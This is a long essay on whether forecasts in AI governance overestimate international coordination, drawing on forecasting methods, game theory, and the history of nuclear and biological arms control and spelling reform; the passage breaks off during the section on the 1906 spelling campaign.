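# Do AI governance forecasts overestimate humanity's capacity to coordinate?

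## What it would mean for forecasts to overestimate coordination

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, company commitments and institutions through which people try to steer how states and companies build and use artificial intelligence. A single government can do much of this, but the most ambitious measures need coordination, meaning that several parties act together on something none of them can achieve alone. Examples are a treaty limiting the computing power that goes into AI models, a pause by all the leading developers, or a licence that rival countries all require before a model is released. The question is whether the people who propose and predict such measures expect more joint action than will happen.

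One view is that forecasts do overestimate coordination, because plans for governing AI assume a degree of cooperation that humanity has rarely achieved. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, finds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on global AI governance, and that most lack the means to constrain powerful states and companies.

The opposite view is that forecasters underestimate how strongly societies react to a danger they can see, an error that the writer Stefan Schubert has named "sleepwalk bias". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) gives this view some support, arguing that an AI crisis could produce lasting international change if decision-makers have treaty texts ready beforehand. Both views could be partly right, since cooperation could be rare in quiet years and quick after a shock. A good forecast would then depend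 mostly on how likely the shock is.

### Proposals, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A proposal is a recommendation about what somebody should do, and it implies nothing about how likely they are to do it. A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that some other event happens first. People constantly confuse the three, which causes much of the disagreement about optimism in AI governance.

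Anna Berg, an invented analyst, publishes a paper urging the ten largest AI developers to report dangerous incidents to one shared office. When a colleague asks how likely they are to do so, she says 4% by the end of 2028. She puts the chance of a serious AI incident at 10%, and says her forecast would be 35% if one came first and 0.5% if none did. These figures are consistent, since 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0395, or about 4%.

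If 2028 ends with no incident and no office, a critic would be wrong to cite Berg's paper as another case of naive faith in cooperation. Berg gave the office a 4% chance, so its absence would be unsurprising. Her 35% estimate could not be scored, because it was conditional on an incident. The paper contained no probability, so it cannot have been a forecasting error. It was not necessarily a waste of time either, because if the office would be worth a hundred times what the campaign for it costs, a 4% chance of success justifies the campaign.

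A proposal can be accused of overestimating coordination when another plan depends on its success. If a government drops its own inspections because it expects Berg's office to do them, the government is implicitly forecasting a nearly 100% chance that the office will succeed. The complaint that AI governance plans overestimate coordination is strongest against unwritten forecasts like this one, which are also the hardest to check.

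Warnings cause a related confusion, because someone who writes that AI is heading for disaster may mean either that they expect disaster or that it will happen if nobody acts. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post, explains that a prediction of disaster can prompt the measures that prevent it. It recommends giving one probability if society does nothing and another if it responds. It also suggests that people's estimates of AI risk vary so widely partly because they assume, without saying so, different responses by governments and companies.

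One reader of the post correctly objected that a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts without creating a paradox. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 50% minus four-tenths of whatever chance the forecaster announces. Announcing 50% lowers the true chance to 30%, while announcing 30% leaves it at 38%. An honest forecaster can settle on about 36%, where the announced and true chances match. A forecast about coordination can instead help make itself true. If a well-known forecaster gives a treaty no chance, some governments may not bother to send negotiators, which makes the treaty less likely.

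### How to tell whether forecasts run too high

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution criterion, the written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. "Leading developers agree to pause" could mean that they issue a joint press statement or that inspectors confirm they have halted training, so the same events could count as a yes on one reading and a no on the other. The rule also includes a deadline. A treaty that takes effect in 2031 counts as a no for a question that closed in 2030, so a forecaster can overestimate the speed of coordination while being right that it will happen.

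The base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. As an invented example, suppose 60% of all treaties take effect within five years, but only 25% of treaties in which rivals give up a weapon they value. A forecast for a proposed AI treaty would then start at 60% or 25%, depending on which group the forecaster compares it with.

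People who know the same history can disagree for this reason. Shlegeris (2020), in *How good is humanity at coordination?*, describes an argument he kept having about nuclear weapons. His opponents pointed out that nobody had used one in war since 1945, and he pointed to the near misses and the reckless things states had done. He granted that he would have lost a bet in 1945 on how many weapons states would fire, but thought he would have won most bets on whether they would behave recklessly. One commenter described part of the dispute as "reference class tennis", which is fair, but the choice of reference class is not arbitrary. It depends on what one wants to predict, and whether there will be a catastrophe is a different question from whether governments will take sensible precautions.

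Medicine has a well-studied version of the same problem. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a model developed where a disease is common may systematically overestimate risk where it is rarer. A forecaster who learned about cooperation from technical standards may likewise overestimate it in arms control, where it is rarer.

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five events given a 20% chance happens. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The table shows four invented forecasters who answer the same ten questions, each about whether some joint measure will take effect by a given date. One of the ten measures does.

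| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 30% on all ten | 30% | 10% | 0.130 |
| Follows the base rate | 10% on all ten | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Dismissive | 0% on all ten | 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| Hopeful but discerning | 90% on the one that happened, 25% on the other nine | 31.5% | 10% | 0.057 |

The hopeful forecaster, who gave each of the ten measures a 30% chance, has a Brier score of (0.7² + 9 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.130. Someone who denies that coordination ever happens scores 0.100, which is better because lower is better. The forecaster with the best score overestimates coordination slightly more than the hopeful one, but could tell the measure that would succeed from the nine that would not. The Brier score rewards that skill along with calibration, so neither a good score nor a bad one shows whether a forecaster overestimates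 coordination.

Forecasts systematically overestimate coordination if their average exceeds the observed frequency across many questions, all worded so that "yes" means the parties acted together. Van Calster and colleagues call this comparison "calibration-in-the-large". They illustrate the effect of poor calibration with two models of heart disease risk, which researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, but one put the risks too high. At the usual threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated model.

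The definition refers to many questions because results on a few can be due to luck. If ten independent events each have a 30% chance, one or none of them will happen about 15% of the time, so the hopeful forecaster in the table might have been unlucky. With a hundred such questions and ten successes, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for drawing a precise calibration curve, and international politics does not produce that many successes. The answers to governance questions are also correlated, since a single election or accident can change dozens at once, so a hundred of them may provide no more information than ten independent ones.

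Some critics would go further and disregard the probabilities altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about forecasts of human extinction from AI. Whatever its merits there, the objection is weaker against forecasts of treaties and laws because, unlike forecasts of extinction, they can build a track record. A forecast that a legislature will pass a bill by December can be checked in December.

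### Four kinds of coordination problem

"Coordination" covers problems of varying difficulty. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes them by their payoffs. The table gives one player's payoffs in three two-player games. The numbers for the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma come from Skyrms (2004), *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*.

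| What happens | Matching | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both join | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| I join, the other does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I stay out, the other joins | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both stay out | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In a matching problem, everyone gains from making the same choice, and it matters little which. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on. "Staying out" here means choosing the other side, and two people who both do so are fine. Once a common choice exists, nobody gains by leaving it. The only difficulty is reaching one, especially when people have already settled on different choices and some must go to the trouble of switching.

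In the stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by doing what the other does, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes. If each hunter gets 4 points for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, a hunter does better by going for the stag only when more than 75% sure that the other will too. If ten hunters must all take part, each needs to be about 97% sure of every one of the other nine. Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand cannot. Experiments give some reason for hope. Skyrms reports that stag was the most common first-round choice across a series of experiments, and that when the game is repeated, groups drift towards all stag or all hare depending on how they began.

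In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, that is, by breaking or staying out of the joint arrangement, whatever the other does. In the table, a defector gets 3 instead of 2 if the other player joins, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does not. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes a common criticism that a true prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of cooperation because mutual cooperation is not stable in it, which would make the problem unsolvable. Real rivals usually meet again, which changes their expected payoffs. Skyrms works out a case in which there is always a 60% chance of another round, and players either defect every time or cooperate until the other defects. Two cooperators then expect 5 each in total, while a defector who meets a cooperator expects 4.5. Defecting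 against a cooperator is no longer the better choice, and the dilemma has become a stag hunt. This works only if each side can see what the other did, which is why verification, or checking compliance, takes up so much of any serious negotiation.

The game that builders of advanced AI are playing depends on how dangerous they think it is. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, modelled two rivals who can each build or abstain. Building costs 1 unit. A lone builder takes 10 from the other, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that everybody loses 10 instead. With a 50% chance of disaster, she found that each side wants to do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt. Her payoffs also show when the game changes. If the chance of disaster is d, building alone yields 9 − 20d, against 0 if both abstain. Building against a builder yields −1 − 10d, against −10 for abstaining.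 The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below a 45% chance of disaster and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%, and above 90% nobody wants to build. Grace says she made up the stakes, so these thresholds are not estimates of real ones.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what stops four heads of AI companies from agreeing to pause when, in her account, all of them call AI a huge and imminent risk. Under the payoffs in her earlier model, one optimist is enough to prevent a pause. A player who puts the danger at 10% builds regardless, and a rival who puts it at 60% then does better by building too (−7 against −10).

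The last kind is the weakest-link problem, in which one failure undoes everyone else's work. A single leak can ruin a secret investigation. If success needs twenty countries and each independently has a 95% chance of doing its part, the effort succeeds about 36% of the time. This resembles a stag hunt with many hunters, except that a country may be willing to cooperate but fail because it is poor or at war. In that case, money and expertise help more than threats do.

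These kinds overlap with a scheme by the economist Scott Barrett, which AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced and applied to advanced AI. In Barrett's scheme, agreeing on common standards normally needs no enforcement, but mutual restraint, such as a ban on nuclear tests, does. Enforcement is hard between states because no world government can provide it. Barrett also warned, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), that the greatest successes so far, including the eradication of smallpox and the protection of the ozone layer, "were relatively easy". So a base rate that pools every kind of problem will be too high for the hard ones, and may be too low for a stag hunt that people have mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma. The following sections therefore sort each case, historical or AI, by the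 kind of problem its parties faced.

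## Nuclear and biological arms control

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of forecasts about whether rivals will refrain from something dangerous. Since 1945, analysts have predicted how many states would build them and whether treaties could limit them, and most of these predictions can now be checked. The first American plan for international control failed, but far fewer states built nuclear weapons than experts in the 1960s and 1970s expected.

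### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan that Williams (2005) calls revolutionary. Governments would hand nuclear technology to an international authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes such proposals as giving the authority control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Security Council would punish violators, and no permanent member could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running.

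The Soviet Union replied within a week, proposing much the same steps in the opposite order. States would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the American side of the bargain as "a pinky promise". The Soviet plan would have had the United States destroy its weapons with no way to check that nobody else was making any. The commission approved the American version in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a control system without the Soviet Union was pointless. Talks continued until the first Soviet test in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body, followed in 1957.

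It is hard to know whether better terms would have helped. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. If so, a fairer sequence might have had a chance. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have wanted one whatever the terms.

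The plan's designers were less naive than its failure suggests. Baruch's proposal grew out of a State Department report of March 1946, which Yusuf (2009) quotes in *Predicting Proliferation* as a rare example of early pessimism. The report predicted that rivalry between states would overwhelm any system of policing, however ingenious, so it recommended that an international body own the dangerous plants instead of inspecting plants owned by others.

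Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study American policy from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about new technologies. They find that governments take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and there is a sense of crisis in international affairs, but warn that support for such proposals can be "tenuous and cynical". Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad. Because a government can propose cooperation when it expects a refusal, official backing for a plan is some evidence that an agreement is possible, but weaker evidence than it seems.

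### How many states would build the bomb

Yusuf compared sixty years of American intelligence estimates and English-language expert writing with the actual spread of nuclear weapons. He found that forecasters consistently expected more nuclear states than emerged, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies.

The most famous forecast of nuclear proliferation came from John F. Kennedy, who spoke at a press conference on 21 March 1963 of 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. In February, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

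Taken as an unconditional forecast, this was a large error, but Kennedy attached a condition. Logan, an analyst at the Cato Institute, quotes him as "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and McNamara's memorandum considered the spread of weapons "with and without" one. Kennedy's number was therefore a forecast of what might happen if policy failed. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban. It probably did little to stop the spread, since it allowed underground tests and neither France nor China joined, but it partly met Kennedy's condition, which makes his number hard to score.

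Other forecasts came with fewer conditions. The table sets four of those that Yusuf collected against the results.

| Who and when | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1963 | Eight named countries might join within a decade | China and Israel did; India and South Africa did later; Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear states by 1995 | Eight |
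| US intelligence, 1966 | Only India could join in the next several years | India tested a device in 1974 |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten named countries had the potential and the incentives | Pakistan and South Africa built weapons |

Beaton named 24 countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1995. Only two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, ever built one, though he did say that arms control might change this course. The 1966 intelligence estimate, which named a single country, stands out as nearly right.

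According to Yusuf, the main mistake was to treat the ability to build a bomb as a wish to have one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making nuclear weapons once it could. His base rate came from very few countries and may have been wrong even then, since Beaton and a co-author estimated that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had not done so.

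Forecasters also expected each new nuclear state to prompt another to build a bomb. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt outlined five possible chains of this kind, running through Asia, the Middle East, Latin America and Europe. Of the countries in these chains that did not yet have a bomb, only Pakistan later built one. South Africa and North Korea also built weapons later, but neither appeared in any of the chains.

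Pessimism about proliferation rose sharply after each of three shocks: the Chinese test of 1964, the Indian test of 1974 and the exposure in 2003 of a black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In 1962 Beaton was an optimist, arguing that the right incentives could persuade capable countries not to build nuclear weapons. In 1966, after the Chinese test, he predicted 32 nuclear states. Pelopidas (2011) suggests in *Oracles of Proliferation* that so many experts made the same error because American analysts shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history in which the future could differ from the past mainly in speed and intensity. If he is right, their forecasts were far from independent.

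Forecasts of when countries would get the bomb were sometimes too late and sometimes too early. In 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and it repeated this in a report issued five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. American intelligence also predicted too late a date for China at first, and then a date several years too early for India. So analysts underestimated how fast a determined government could build a bomb, and they thought more governments were determined to build one than actually were.

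American forecasts of the Soviet arsenal were worse. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. In the late 1960s American intelligence expected as many as 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers, but the Soviet Union ended up with about 100. Yusuf adds that alarming estimates pushed governments towards arms control but also gave the American military a reason to build more than it needed.

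Expectations about treaties followed a different path, too high in the first decades of the Cold War and too low in its last. Yusuf describes optimism about disarmament in the 1950s that faded steadily until, by the 1980s, experts had almost given up on it. They were right that states would not abolish nuclear weapons. But most experts in the early 1980s also foresaw a relentless arms race, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. In 1990 two American specialists warned that, without significant cuts by the superpowers, most developing countries might refuse to renew the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. The superpowers did make cuts, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Experts in the early 1990s saw no chance of a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. Governments signed one in 1996, though the US Senate rejected it and it has never taken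 effect.

### Treaty, alliances or cost

The gap between forecast and result has at least three possible causes, and only some of them involve joint action. A country that never wanted the bomb, for example, was not cooperating with anyone by going without it. The gap therefore does not show that forecasters underestimated coordination in the sense used here.

The simplest explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons is cost. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a major reason is that most countries have found the weapons a waste of money and scientific talent. Yusuf's evidence fits this, because most countries on the lists of suspected proliferators never started a weapons programme.

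Alliances also help explain why some countries did not build the bomb. A country under American protection has less need for its own bomb and more to lose by building one. US intelligence estimated in 1960 that European countries would hold back from building bombs as long as they trusted American guarantees. Yusuf counts Sweden, Japan and West Germany as the three most obvious errors in the forecasts, and Japan and West Germany were under American protection. Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) likewise finds dire predictions least convincing for countries with close ties to the United States. Protection could also come with pressure, as when Washington made South Korea and Taiwan stop secret nuclear work.

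The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had already tested weapons promised to work towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire weapons and to accept inspection of their civilian nuclear sites, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Six states built a bomb in the 23 years before the treaty, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having one. Only four have done so in the 58 years since, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The rate fell from about one state every four years to one every fourteen or fifteen.

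The treaty can't be credited with all of this drop, because the states that most wanted nuclear weapons would have built them first anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. South Africa joined after it had dismantled its weapons, and North Korea joined, cheated and left. Almost every other member has kept its promise, but many joined because they did not want weapons, which makes it hard to tell how much the treaty achieved. Estimates of what treaties achieve in general have the same problem.

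Japan and West Germany are the best test, because they had the means to build nuclear weapons and the forecasters expected them to do so. Neither ratified the treaty until the mid-1970s, more than a decade after McNamara put them on his list, so it cannot explain their restraint in the 1960s. American protection probably does. The treaty did more later, by letting neighbours check one another's reactors. Nobody can measure these effects precisely. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, criticise the statistical studies that try, because it is often unclear when a weapons programme began or ended, researchers rarely test whether other dates would change their results, and the studies leave out motives such as prestige.

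If alliances were the main reason nuclear weapons spread to fewer countries than predicted, the coordination that forecasters missed was mainly between a protector and the countries it protected. Such coordination is easier to achieve than an agreement between rivals.

### How long agreements between rivals took

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, were the first negotiations in which the superpowers limited their main nuclear forces. The United States proposed a freeze on such weapons in January 1964. President Johnson suggested talks in early 1967, and the two governments announced them in July 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed them. Talks opened in November 1969, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed the resulting agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. That was eight years after the first proposal, five after Johnson suggested talks and two and a half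 after the first meeting, so a forecaster has to know which starting point a question uses.

| Agreement | First proposal or talks | Signature | Approximate time | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, proposal by Ireland | July 1968 | 10 years | In force; North Korea left |
| SALT I | January 1964, American freeze proposal | May 1972 | 8 years | Limits on offensive weapons lapsed in 1977; the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 |
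| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968, proposal by Britain | April 1972 | 4 years | In force, without inspections |
| SALT II | November 1972, talks open | June 1979 | 6½ years | The United States never ratified it |
| INF Treaty | 1980, first talks | December 1987 | 7 years | Ended in August 2019 |
| New START | April 2009, agreement to negotiate | April 2010 | 1 year | Expired in February 2026 |

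New START was quick because its negotiators could adapt inspection rules from an earlier treaty. The others took between four and ten years. Even these figures make the process look better than it was, because the table includes only attempts that ended in a signature and so omits the Baruch Plan.

SALT also shows that a successful agreement can be modest. ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, cites SALT in *Cold War to Code War* as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate, but concedes that it did not reduce arsenals. The superpowers also had motives besides safety. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage at once in the treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers were also trying to contain challenges to their joint global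 dominance.

### Why inspection is so hard to agree on

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states rarely agree to limit their arms. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. As in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals who arm to match each other would both be better off if they agreed to arm less. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove its rival's fear by letting in the rival's inspectors, so they try to explain why states refuse inspections.

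Their model has one state that can secretly try to build a new weapon and a rival that can watch it and respond with sanctions, arms or war. In each period an attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone knows. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. An agreement avoids the waste of an arms race or war, and S is the value it saves. G is what the new weapon would be worth to the cheater, compared with getting caught, and δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period. When the rival relies only on spies and satellites, an agreement can work if

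δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the most the rival can take away as punishment, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 2, the rival needs about a 31% chance of detecting a failed attempt if the weapon is worth 5, and about 68% if it is worth 8. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. It is stricter for weapons that are decisive or quick to build, and harder to meet for those that resemble civilian goods.

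If spies and satellites are not good enough to detect cheating, the state has to admit inspectors, and a visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. If inspections give the rival too large an advantage, it gains more by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit on openness the security requirement. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is intrusive enough to deter cheating and still safe for the inspected state. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

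In negotiations between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build in open shipyards where spies can count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because a factory for civilian planes could soon make bombers and only intrusive inspection could detect the change. Britain refused such inspection, partly to hide how weak its forces were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing "the bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany.

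Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even though it had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he was protecting his life and his government, and that if inspections had not threatened his security, there would have been an agreement and no war in 2003.

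The Cold War offers pairs of similar negotiations with different results. The freeze of 1964 would have needed inspectors on both sides' territory, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked too. By the time of SALT, satellites could count missile silos from space, so the negotiators dropped inspection. They also changed what they were limiting, from missiles to launchers, because launchers were what a satellite could see. (Coe and Vaynman's appendix gives 1979 as the date of SALT I, but that is the year of SALT II.)

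The INF Treaty banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could lose track of their mobile launchers, so the treaty needed inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", until its own officials realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same rights. The Americans then narrowed their demand to one Soviet missile factory. Soviet political leaders also came to accept inspections, after deciding that the army was resisting them mainly to hide its own disorder. The factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to that of a banned one, so American engineers devised an X-ray scanner that could tell the two apart at the gate while revealing little else. People who hope to verify AI agreements through chips are looking for a similar tool, one that can confirm compliance without revealing much else.

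Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries. This figure shows that the cases are important, but not that the conflict between transparency and security caused 40% of failures, since Coe and Vaynman chose the settings rather than drawing them at random from all attempts. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her definition is broad and includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Neither work gives the number of failed attempts, so the success rate cannot be calculated from them. The count does show that arms control agreements, though rare, have been made many times.

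The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. This is a useful caution, but the INF case counts against its strongest form, because the Soviet Union gave up missiles it had spent heavily to deploy.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, these weapons should be among the hardest to control by treaty. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a dangerous stockpile takes up little space. Inspectors would have to look inside drug companies and military research centres, where they could learn much besides whether the treaty is being broken. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the convention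 in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975 with no inspections, although the theory predicts no agreement at all.

The United States could sign the Biological Weapons Convention because it gave up little by doing so. Nixon had unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear ones. In terms of the earlier games, the United States preferred not to have the weapons whatever the other side did. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

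So the theory failed to predict the treaty but would have predicted the cheating. A forecaster in 1968 would have been right to say that the superpowers would agree to ban biological weapons within five years, but wrong to say that both would stop making them. The second forecast matters more to a government deciding whether it is safe.

Later attempts to add inspections went as the theory would suggest. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who report that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, even though it already knew of the enormous Soviet effort. From 1995 negotiators drafted a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheating and would expose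 defence and business secrets. These objections match the theory's transparency and security requirements.

American resistance to inspections seems to have been more lasting than one president's opinions, since the administration of George W. Bush's father had taken much the same position ten years earlier. The younger Bush's administration may also have disliked treaties in general, and it announced that December that it would leave the treaty on missile defence. Many other governments, including European ones, were ready to accept the protocol. They had smaller programmes to protect, so openness was easier for them.

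### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. Its inspections ended in 2001, after both sides had destroyed the missiles it banned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new missile that broke the treaty's limits. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The five-year delay gives some support to the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. American officials also wanted to leave because China had never joined and was free to build the same missiles.

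New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that the Biden administration extended it for five years as one of its first acts in security policy. By then the pandemic had halted inspections, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West was helping Ukraine strike Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Whatever his other motives, his complaint clearly illustrates the security requirement, because a state at war will not let its enemy's main supplier inspect its bases.

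New START expired on 5 February 2026. The main offer to replace it came from Putin, who said in September 2025 that Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year if the United States did the same. This would have been a much weaker commitment than a treaty, with no inspections. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) had already described the collapse of the Cold War system and asked what would bring the rivals back to serious talks.

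Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to reach agreements when political upheaval in one country makes the other unsure of its intentions, which suggests that agreements are hard to forecast. A government that is certain its rival will cheat does not negotiate, but one that thinks its rival has an even chance of being sincere may take the risk if it gets strict monitoring. The INF talks broke down in late 1983, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. A forecaster in 1983 would have had good reasons to think a treaty unlikely, but putting the chance near zero would have been a mistake, because it would have assumed that the same kind of people would go on governing the Soviet Union.

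## Spelling reform

Arms control is hard partly because a government can gain by cheating. Spelling offers no comparable gain, since a writer who keeps "colour" after everybody else has switched to "color" only looks old-fashioned. Spelling is a matching problem, so one might expect agreement to come easily.

Spelling reform is hard to start because the first person to write "thru" in a job application looks ignorant, even if the spelling is sensible. Suppose, as in the earlier table of games, that matching another writer is worth 1 and failing to match is worth 0, and that learning the new spelling subtracts 0.2. If a share p of writers have already switched, switching yields p − 0.2 and not switching yields 1 − p. A writer therefore gains by switching only when more than 60% of the others have done so, which means a country can keep a spelling that most of its people would prefer to drop.

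Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, studied how new forms replaced old ones in about 5 million texts published between 1800 and 2008. They looked at 23 spellings that the Royal Spanish Academy changed by rule, 900 American spellings that dictionaries promoted, and forms that no authority settled, such as two interchangeable endings of the Spanish past subjunctive. In their model, a fraction c of writers always use the same form, a fraction γ of the rest follow the authority, and the others copy the mix of forms they find in print. The gap between a new form's present share and its final share is multiplied each year by (1 − c)(1 − γ). Their estimates of γ are 0.2 for the Academy, 0.02 for the dictionaries and practically zero for the subjunctive. With their values of c, the gap halves in about 3 years under the Academy,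 30 under the dictionaries and 140 with no authority.

These figures show how fast successful changes spread, not how often reforms succeed, because Amato and colleagues studied words whose spelling did change. They aligned the American words by the year the new spelling overtook the old. Noah Webster, whose 1828 dictionary helped establish "color" and "center", also wanted "tung" and "wimmen", which did not catch on. The Academy may also have had a head start, since the new spellings already made up 42% of uses on average in the year of its rulings.

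### The American campaign of 1906

In March 1906 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie began paying for a Simplified Spelling Board in New York. Its members included Mark Twain, the philosopher William James and the editors of leading dictionaries. Carnegie hoped that easier spelling would make English the world's language and so help bring universal peace. The Board's first circular, which Mental Floss quotes, claimed that spelling kept American children one to two years behind German ones and that useless letters wasted millions of dollars a year.

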